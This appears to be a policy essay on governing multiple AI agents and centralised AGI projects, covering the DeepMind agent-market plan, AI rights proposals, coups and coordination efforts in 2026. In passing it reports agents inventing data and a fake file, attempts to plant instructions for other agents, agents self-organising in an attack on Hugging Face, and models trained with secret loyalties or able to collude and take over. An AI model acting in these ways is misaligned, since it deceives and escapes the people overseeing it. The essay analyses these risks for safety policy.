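An organisation that owns all the agents can read all their records, test them together and halt any of them. An organisation whose agent deals with another organisation's agent can usually see only its own half of the exchange. It can't test the other agent beforehand or change that agent's instructions, and it can't reverse a deal or recover private data without the other side's cooperation. A legal dispute over something the agents did in a second may take months.

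The organisations may also want different things. A company's own agents can misunderstand one another, but unlike agents from different companies, they normally have no reason to overcharge one another. A company might not even want to stop its agents from colluding with a competitor's, since customers bear the cost.

Singular governance can also fail, as OpenAI's experience showed. Reid and colleagues also describe the AI Village, an experiment in which one non-profit runs agents based on several companies' models. In 2025 one agent invented a list of 93 contacts, and another created an empty file with the list's name. Four agents then spent four days looking for the list. People repeatedly told them it didn't exist, but the file seemed to prove that it did. Using different models did not stop the mistake from spreading, but the non-profit could see what was happening and had the authority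 to end it.

Open environments have no such operator. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 people, an average of almost 90 each. Anyone who judged an opinion there by how many agents shared it could be badly misled. Another study found 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant instructions for other agents to follow.

The DeepMind plan amounts to federated governance with an unusually strong shared body, which could join the two halves of each record and test agents from different companies together. But it could do this only for agents inside the market. If bonds, taxes and checks made trading there expensive, some owners would prefer a market without them. An agent might also persuade another to finish a deal through an outside service. Tomašev and colleagues want international standards so that badly behaved agents have no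 safe haven. Governments as well as companies would have to agree to those standards.

There may still be time to set such standards. When Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026, few had deliberately connected agents from different parts of their business, and most agents that dealt with the public had narrow tasks. Payment companies were moving faster. In January, Mastercard had launched a service in Australia that let AI agents complete purchases.

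### Drexler's AI services

The idea that having many AI systems could make AI safer is older than the DeepMind plan. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed a model called Comprehensive AI Services. As Tomašev and colleagues summarise it, superintelligent abilities are more likely to come from many limited services than from one all-purpose agent.

If a city wanted a bridge, for example, one service might produce designs, another might test their strength and a third might estimate the cost. City officials would choose among the results, and could ask a competing service to check the strength calculations. No service would need a lasting goal or any plan for the world beyond its task. Drexler thought AI services could even improve AI technology in this way, without a single system that rewrote its own code.

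This would remove much of the reason to fear a takeover, but customers may not want to coordinate the services themselves. Someone who wants a bridge would probably pay for an agent that manages the whole project. Once that agent can hire any service it needs, the network can pursue long-term goals even if none of the services has any. The DeepMind plan starts from a picture much like Drexler's and adds safeguards against this.

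### Contract and property rights for AIs

Drexler hoped to avoid AIs with goals of their own. In "AI Rights for Human Safety" (2024), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein ask what to do if such AIs exist anyway. They argue that current law gives AIs and humans a reason to attack each other. Humans can switch off or retrain an AI whose goals conflict with theirs, so the AI has little to lose by resisting. Humans who understand this have a reason to attack first, which gives the AI even more reason to do so.

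Salib and Goldstein propose to let AIs make contracts, own property and sue over certain harms. An AI could then pursue its goals by trading with people, and it would lose all future trade if it attacked them. A general promise to leave AIs alone might not be credible, but each side could begin with small deals and see whether the other kept its word.

The argument depends on how much the trade is worth. Suppose an AI could gain 100 once by seizing what humans own, or 10 every year by trading with them. If it values each year's gain at a fraction δ of the previous year's, trade is worth

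10 + 10δ + 10δ² + … = 10 / (1 − δ),

which is more than 100 if δ is greater than 0.9. A fairly patient AI would keep the peace. If trade with humans brought only 1 a year, δ would have to be greater than 0.99. The risk that an attack might fail would make peace more attractive in both cases.

Humans could have something to sell even if AIs were better at everything. An AI that earns $1,000 an hour designing drugs gains by paying a person $20 an hour to do its filing, though it could file faster itself. But this shows only that an AI gains more by trading with people than by ignoring them. An AI strong enough to take people's land and electricity might gain more by doing so than by employing them.

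Giving AIs rights would also require a way to identify which AI holds them. A court can't enforce a contract against an agent that has deleted itself or split into many copies. *How to Count AIs*, a later paper by Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, takes up this problem among others. AIs that own property could also become rich enough to influence the courts that protect everyone else's property.

### Agreements that leave people out

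Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), make a more basic objection in their online supplement, *Won't AIs need the rule of law?* They accept that several superhuman AIs might want property rights and a way to settle disputes, but argue that the AIs could set up such a system among themselves and leave humans out of it.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI could steal from humans without losing the trust of other AIs. AIs could consistently respect one another's property and ignore ours, just as nobody considers a farmer a thief for taking eggs from his hens. AIs might also be able to make agreements in ways that humans could not. Two AIs might inspect each other, as Yudkowsky suggested in 2008, or together build a third that both could trust to represent them. People who tried to join such a deal would be unable to tell a fair design from one that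 would cheat them.

Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the big decisions. It is safe to predict that humans would end up running the city, even though nobody can predict how. They think laws that put humans in charge of much more capable AIs would fail in the same way.

*Won’t AIs need the rule of law?* treats any number of instances as a single AI if they work toward the same end and don't seriously compete. On this view, many AIs might offer no more protection than one. Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim to know whether one AI or many will emerge, but they think a plan that needs AIs to have trouble coordinating is off to a bad start.

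The July attack on Hugging Face gives this some support, since hundreds of OpenAI's agents organised themselves without being told to. But some refused to take part, and agents with different owners and goals might find it harder to agree.

The comparison with mice is also imperfect because people choose how to train AIs and can make agreements with them, while mice did not design humans and can't read our laws. Some powerful AIs might also take people's side, as Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein hope. Contract rights and market rules can't create that loyalty, but they can make cooperation more profitable for AIs that still need something from people. They also give overseers a chance to detect a conspiracy while its members are still weak enough to stop.

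### Supervising the operator

The DeepMind plan is vulnerable even if no AIs conspire, because someone has to run the directory of identities, keep the ledger and decide when to halt trading. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or a patchwork AGI, could take control of these central institutions and disable the safeguards or use them against others. For example, an operator could suspend a competitor's agents and call it a safety measure. If every important agent had to trade in one market, its operator would have some of the power that people fear in a singleton.

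Tomašev and colleagues want the people in charge to be accountable and incorruptible, but they leave open how to achieve this. They do propose several independent overseers and mention "regulatory markets", in which licensed private auditors and insurers compete to provide oversight. A government would still have to issue the licences and make sure auditors didn't compete by being lenient.

One of the plan's safeguards, keeping the conditions for halting trade secret, makes the operator harder to supervise. Agents can't easily avoid conditions they don't know, but customers and journalists can't check whether the operator applies them fairly. An outside inspector could see the conditions in confidence, though the public would then have to trust the inspector.

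Dividing the operator's powers would make capture harder. One body could keep the ledger, another could halt trading, and a court could hear complaints from owners whose agents had lost access. But in an emergency, several bodies might take too long to agree. The Chicago exchange stopped E-mini trading within moments in 2010 because its computers could do so without anyone else's consent. An agent market could also halt automatically, with a court reviewing the decision afterwards, if the bodies had agreed beforehand on what should trigger a halt.

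## One central AI project

The DeepMind plan would centralise the supervision of AI agents but let many companies build them. Other proposals would also centralise the building, by giving one national or international project the job of developing the most capable AI. These are the closest practical proposals to a single powerful AI under human control, though the project might run millions of instances. The project would not be a singleton while it had serious competitors, so whether it became one would depend largely on what the proposal would do about rivals.

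### National and international versions

The best-known national version is modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme of this kind to reach AGI. It wanted the government to offer leading AI companies long contracts and more money, which would not necessarily merge them or close any of them. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that no start-up could handle superintelligence, and predicted some form of US government project by 2027 or 2028. Neither project would by itself stop China from running its own.

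An international project could include more of the potential rivals. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* weighs the arguments for and against one and includes a draft treaty. It tentatively concludes that such a project is feasible and desirable, but says the details are probably wrong. Forethought doesn't currently plan to take most of this research further, according to *The International AGI Project Series* (2026).

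Countries outside an international project could still compete with it. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a stricter arrangement, a Multinational AGI Consortium that would be the only institution permitted to develop advanced AI. Its member states would forbid all other such work and would need some way to detect large training runs, including those in countries that had not joined. If they succeeded, the consortium and the governments behind it would come close to being a singleton, at least in AI.

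A central project might also form voluntarily. In its charter, quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), OpenAI commits to stop competing with and start helping a safety-conscious project that shares its values and comes close to AGI first. But OpenAI would presumably decide for itself whether a rival qualified, and the rival would have to want the help.

Forethought disagrees with people who think that training will become too expensive for more than one project, making centralisation inevitable. Suppose that training an AGI costs $80 billion and the market for it is worth $200 billion. Two projects that split the market equally would each earn $100 billion, so both could cover their costs. Governments will probably want to be closely involved, but they could work through contracts with several companies, as they do in defence.

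### Ending the race between companies

The strongest argument for a merger is that companies in a race can't easily stop to investigate a problem. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Suppose the leader is two months ahead of its nearest American rival and nine months ahead of China. If it stops for three months, the American rival overtakes it. A merged American project could stop for three months and still be six months ahead of China.

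Forethought's paper on a single Western project argues that centralizing AI development would reduce racing less than it seems. Teams inside one project could race each other, and regulation could slow a race between several companies. Competition also gives companies some reasons to be careful. They may publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals, check one another's systems for faults, and build safer products if customers can tell the difference.

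Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "Race to the Top" and describes one way it works. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic also pushes others to race towards superintelligence, and that the safety standards at the "top" are still far too low.

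A merger might also lengthen America's lead over China. If American companies pooled their computers, they could make faster progress early on, then use some of their lead to pause at the most dangerous stage.

But Forethought lists several reasons why this might not work. China might respond by centralising its own AI development, perhaps more efficiently, or by trying to slow the merged project down, for example by blockading Taiwan. The project might also be bureaucratic and less inventive than the companies it replaced. And if politicians had created it to beat China, they might find it very hard to order a pause near the end, even with a comfortable lead.

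### Security, tests and pauses

A single project would have fewer security systems to defend, and probably more government help in defending them. If three companies each have an independent 10% chance per year of losing their model's weights to thieves, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. For a single project with the same level of security, it would be 10%.

The single project would also be a more attractive target. If the extra attacks raised its chance of a theft to 30%, the merger would have made theft slightly more likely. The thief would also be certain to get the most advanced American model, whereas a thief who robbed one of three companies might get the second or third best. A very large project could also have more staff to bribe and more buildings to break into than the separate companies combined.

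Forethought thinks a central project's weights would be harder to steal, but that thieves would try harder to get them. On balance, it expects that merging the projects would help more with keeping dangerous models from small groups than from China, which has the skill and money to keep trying. It also sees no reason in principle why the US government couldn't protect several projects, or require them to protect themselves.

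Testing would be simpler in one project, because staff could use the same tests on every model. But if a test missed some kind of deception, it would miss it in every leading model, and outside researchers would have no comparable model to help them find the mistake.

The head of a central project could also pause all AI development, which nobody could do when OpenAI paused alone in August 2026. But the same person could insist that development continue, and staff who thought this reckless would have no competitor to go to that might act on their concerns.

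### Fewer outside checks

Forethought regards the concentration of power as the main reason not to merge AI projects. When there are several companies, each has experts who can recognise malpractice at a competitor and a commercial reason to expose it, and a merger removes both.

A central project could also leave everyone else with weaker AI. A company that keeps its best model to itself loses customers to rivals that sell theirs. Without that competition, a central project could keep its best model and sell an inferior one. Hospitals, newspapers and opposition parties might then be trying to check the power of a government whose AI was years ahead of anything they could buy.

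A single project would probably be closer to the government than several would. A president has limited time and can follow one project in far more detail than five. This closeness could improve supervision, but it would also make the government and the project less independent of each other, leaving people with fewer places to turn if the two acted together.

Even without a merger, power would not be widely spread. In January 2026, Amodei called AI companies themselves a tier of risk, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). He pointed out that they control large data centres, know best how to use their models, and could influence tens or hundreds of millions of users. If two or three companies would hold most of the power anyway, merging them would change less than merging twenty would.

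### The One Ring

Some critics compare a central project to the One Ring in J. R. R. Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings*, which gives its owner power over everyone else and corrupts even people who want to use it for good. These critics worry more about what happens to the owner afterwards than about who should pick up the ring, which was the question in Hanson's image of a ring on a pedestal.

The critics argue that people behave reasonably well partly because they depend on others with roughly as much power. Someone who treats colleagues badly may lose their help, and a company that cheats may lose its customers. Someone with overwhelming power needs nobody's help and can ignore everybody's criticism. This would explain Acton's remark that power tends to corrupt, and it applies to organisations as much as to individuals, even if the AI itself isn't evil. A powerful project would also attract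 people who wanted to control it for the wrong reasons, so its leaders in ten years might be very different from its founders.

A second objection would apply even if the owner stayed kind. Everyone else would live well only as long as the owner allowed it, like slaves with a generous master. On this view, gaining the power to take over the world wrongs other people even before anyone misuses that power. An international project with the real consent of many countries' citizens would be less objectionable, but if AI progressed very quickly, there might be no time to ask them.

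A central project could still be the right choice, because the alternatives could be worse. Having three powerful AIs with separate owners would not completely solve the problem, because the owners could collude. But the argument implies that people who choose a central project should admit what they are doing to everyone else, and should be suspicious of reasons for it that also justify giving themselves more power.

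### Seizing power without many helpers

In the past, even dictators needed many people to carry out their orders. Soldiers could refuse to fire on a crowd, officials could delay, and clerks could leak to the press. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this limit on rulers, because a small group could use AI systems for work that now takes thousands of cooperative people. Kulveit and colleagues feared that people would gradually lose this kind of leverage without anyone intending it, while Davidson and colleagues worry that someone will use the loss to take over.

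They describe three ways it could happen:

- A head of state could openly replace soldiers and officials with AIs that obey only him.
- Someone inside an AI project could secretly train its models to be loyal to him. If those models helped to build the next ones, they could pass the loyalty on, and armies and ministries might later buy AIs that contained it.
- A small group could keep the most capable AI for itself and use it to plan a coup, design weapons or break into other people's computers.

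A plot is more likely to stay secret if it needs fewer helpers. Suppose a plot needs 1,000 people and each has an independent 1% chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody does is 0.99^1,000, or about 0.004%. If AIs do most of the work and the plot needs only ten people, the chance is about 90%. Real plotters do better than the first figure suggests, because they choose their helpers carefully, frighten them, or don't tell them what the orders are for. Successful coups have sometimes needed only a few battalions, as long as the rest of the army stayed out of the way. But a ruler who wants to keep power afterwards has usually needed far more people, and AI could also do their work.

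A central project would make the second and third methods easier, because there would be fewer independent experts who could find a secret loyalty and no competitor with AI of similar strength to use against the plotters. The first method depends more on how a government uses AI than on how many companies build it, so keeping several companies would do less to prevent it.

An AI that always obeyed its owner would be an ideal helper in a coup, but the plotters would take a large risk by relying on it. They would have to trust their AIs with weapons and secrets while having few people to monitor the AIs, and an AI with goals of its own might keep the power it had seized.

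### Safeguards and what they cost

Davidson and colleagues recommend training AIs to refuse to help anyone seize power, including the people in charge of the AIs. Developers would publish these rules, and outside experts would examine models and training records for secret loyalties. This would restore something like the check that soldiers provide when they refuse illegal orders. But it would complicate oversight, because the AI would not always obey, and somebody would have to decide which orders were illegitimate. During a disputed election, both sides might claim to be the lawful government. The outside experts would also need access to some of the project's most sensitive material, which would give thieves more people to target.

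Forethought suggests another option, in which a central project could carry out only the first and largest stage of training, along with safety tests. It would then have to share models nearly as good as its best with several private companies, which would adapt them and sell access. The public would get better AI, and the project would have less power. However, overseers would have to watch every company's version, and a fault in the original model could appear in all of them. The companies would also depend on the project's willingness to keep sharing.

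The law could also forbid the project to advertise, invest in media companies or lobby politicians. These limits are simple to write, but Forethought asks what would stop a project from ignoring them once it had enormous power. The project could also reverse a policy of sharing its models, whereas a company that shares its models to keep its customers has a reason to continue.

Several projects could instead continue under common rules. A public body might have to approve the training of any significantly more capable AI. To stop the leader from getting too far ahead, the law might also require it to sell competitors the weights of any model trained with a tenth as much "effective compute" as its best one. Effective compute is the amount of computation, adjusted for improvements in training methods. Regulators would have to measure those improvements, which companies have reasons to hide,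 and more organisations would hold weights worth stealing. The body that approved training would also need supervision, as the operator of an agent market would.

So each safeguard removes some of the simplicity that made a single project attractive. Forethought's best guess is that centralising Western AI development would probably do more harm than good, but it is very uncertain and says no one should be confident of the opposite. It also thinks the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects. The guess depends partly on the belief that misaligned AI has less than a 10% chance of causing catastrophe. Someone who put the chance at 50% could accept much more concentration of power if merging the projects would reduce that risk.

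### Coordination in late 2026

By the end of 2026, the most prominent efforts aimed to coordinate AI developers without merging them. In July, an open letter called for ways to verify a slowdown and to hold every company to the same rules at the same time (Fortune, 2026). In September, Amodei (2026) proposed a more detailed plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He worried that AI was speeding up its own development, and that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over computers across the whole internet.

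His plan had three steps:

1. Each leading company would give a team of outside evaluators lasting access like that of its own employees. Some banks already have regulators working alongside their staff in this way.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress.
3. Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, especially China.

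Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same. The second step is legally difficult. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination* describes a fear inside AI companies that working with competitors could get them into trouble under competition law. Customers might be unable to tell a joint slowdown for safety from a cartel. On the third step, Amodei insisted that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and he supported limits on China's access to advanced chips, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

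Neither government welcomed the plan. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance. But later that month, the two countries agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents and to hold further talks. A hotline could help one country warn the other about escaped agents, but it gives neither the right to inspect or stop the other's projects.

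On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to monitor their models, have an internal team check that the monitoring worked, hire an outside auditor, and make a board committee responsible for the whole system. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* notes that Microsoft's chief executive attended but did not sign, and that nobody can enforce the accord in court.

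The accord makes every company "responsible for developing its own technology safely" (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026), which is almost the opposite of a central project. Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that there is no common auditor or testing method. Two companies could therefore pass their audits by meeting quite different standards, though the signatories did agree to meet regularly to develop shared standards.

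On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, in which he asked for laws. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) summarises his proposals. Companies would have to assess risks before training advanced models or using them internally. Independent testers would examine the models, and the government could block unsafe ones. The laws would also require embedded evaluators and make companies meet safety thresholds before advancing further. Companies might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop its successors.

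The waiting period would limit how fast AI could improve itself. If each model helped build the next, a 60-day wait would allow at most about six generations a year, and a 90-day wait about four. Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on its most advanced new models, which would allow up to 26 generations a year if training took no time. It has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment.

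Other companies have no obligation to follow. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, Freedom Bunker reports. According to thezvi, companies have not given the outside evaluators the full access that employees have, partly to protect commercial secrets. He also doubts that audits would constrain a company determined to get around them.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further and have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. Amodei thinks even a pause is neither feasible nor desirable. OpenAI agrees with him that companies should not set the rules alone, and wants democratic processes to decide the pace of AI development.

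Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei's plan would make the regulator a single point of failure. He argues that Amodei wrote at length about aligning AI but said nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off, and that established companies would end up writing the rules. A captured regulator could favour some companies or block their competitors, but it would be less dangerous than a captured central project because it would have no powerful AI of its own to use against anyone who resisted.
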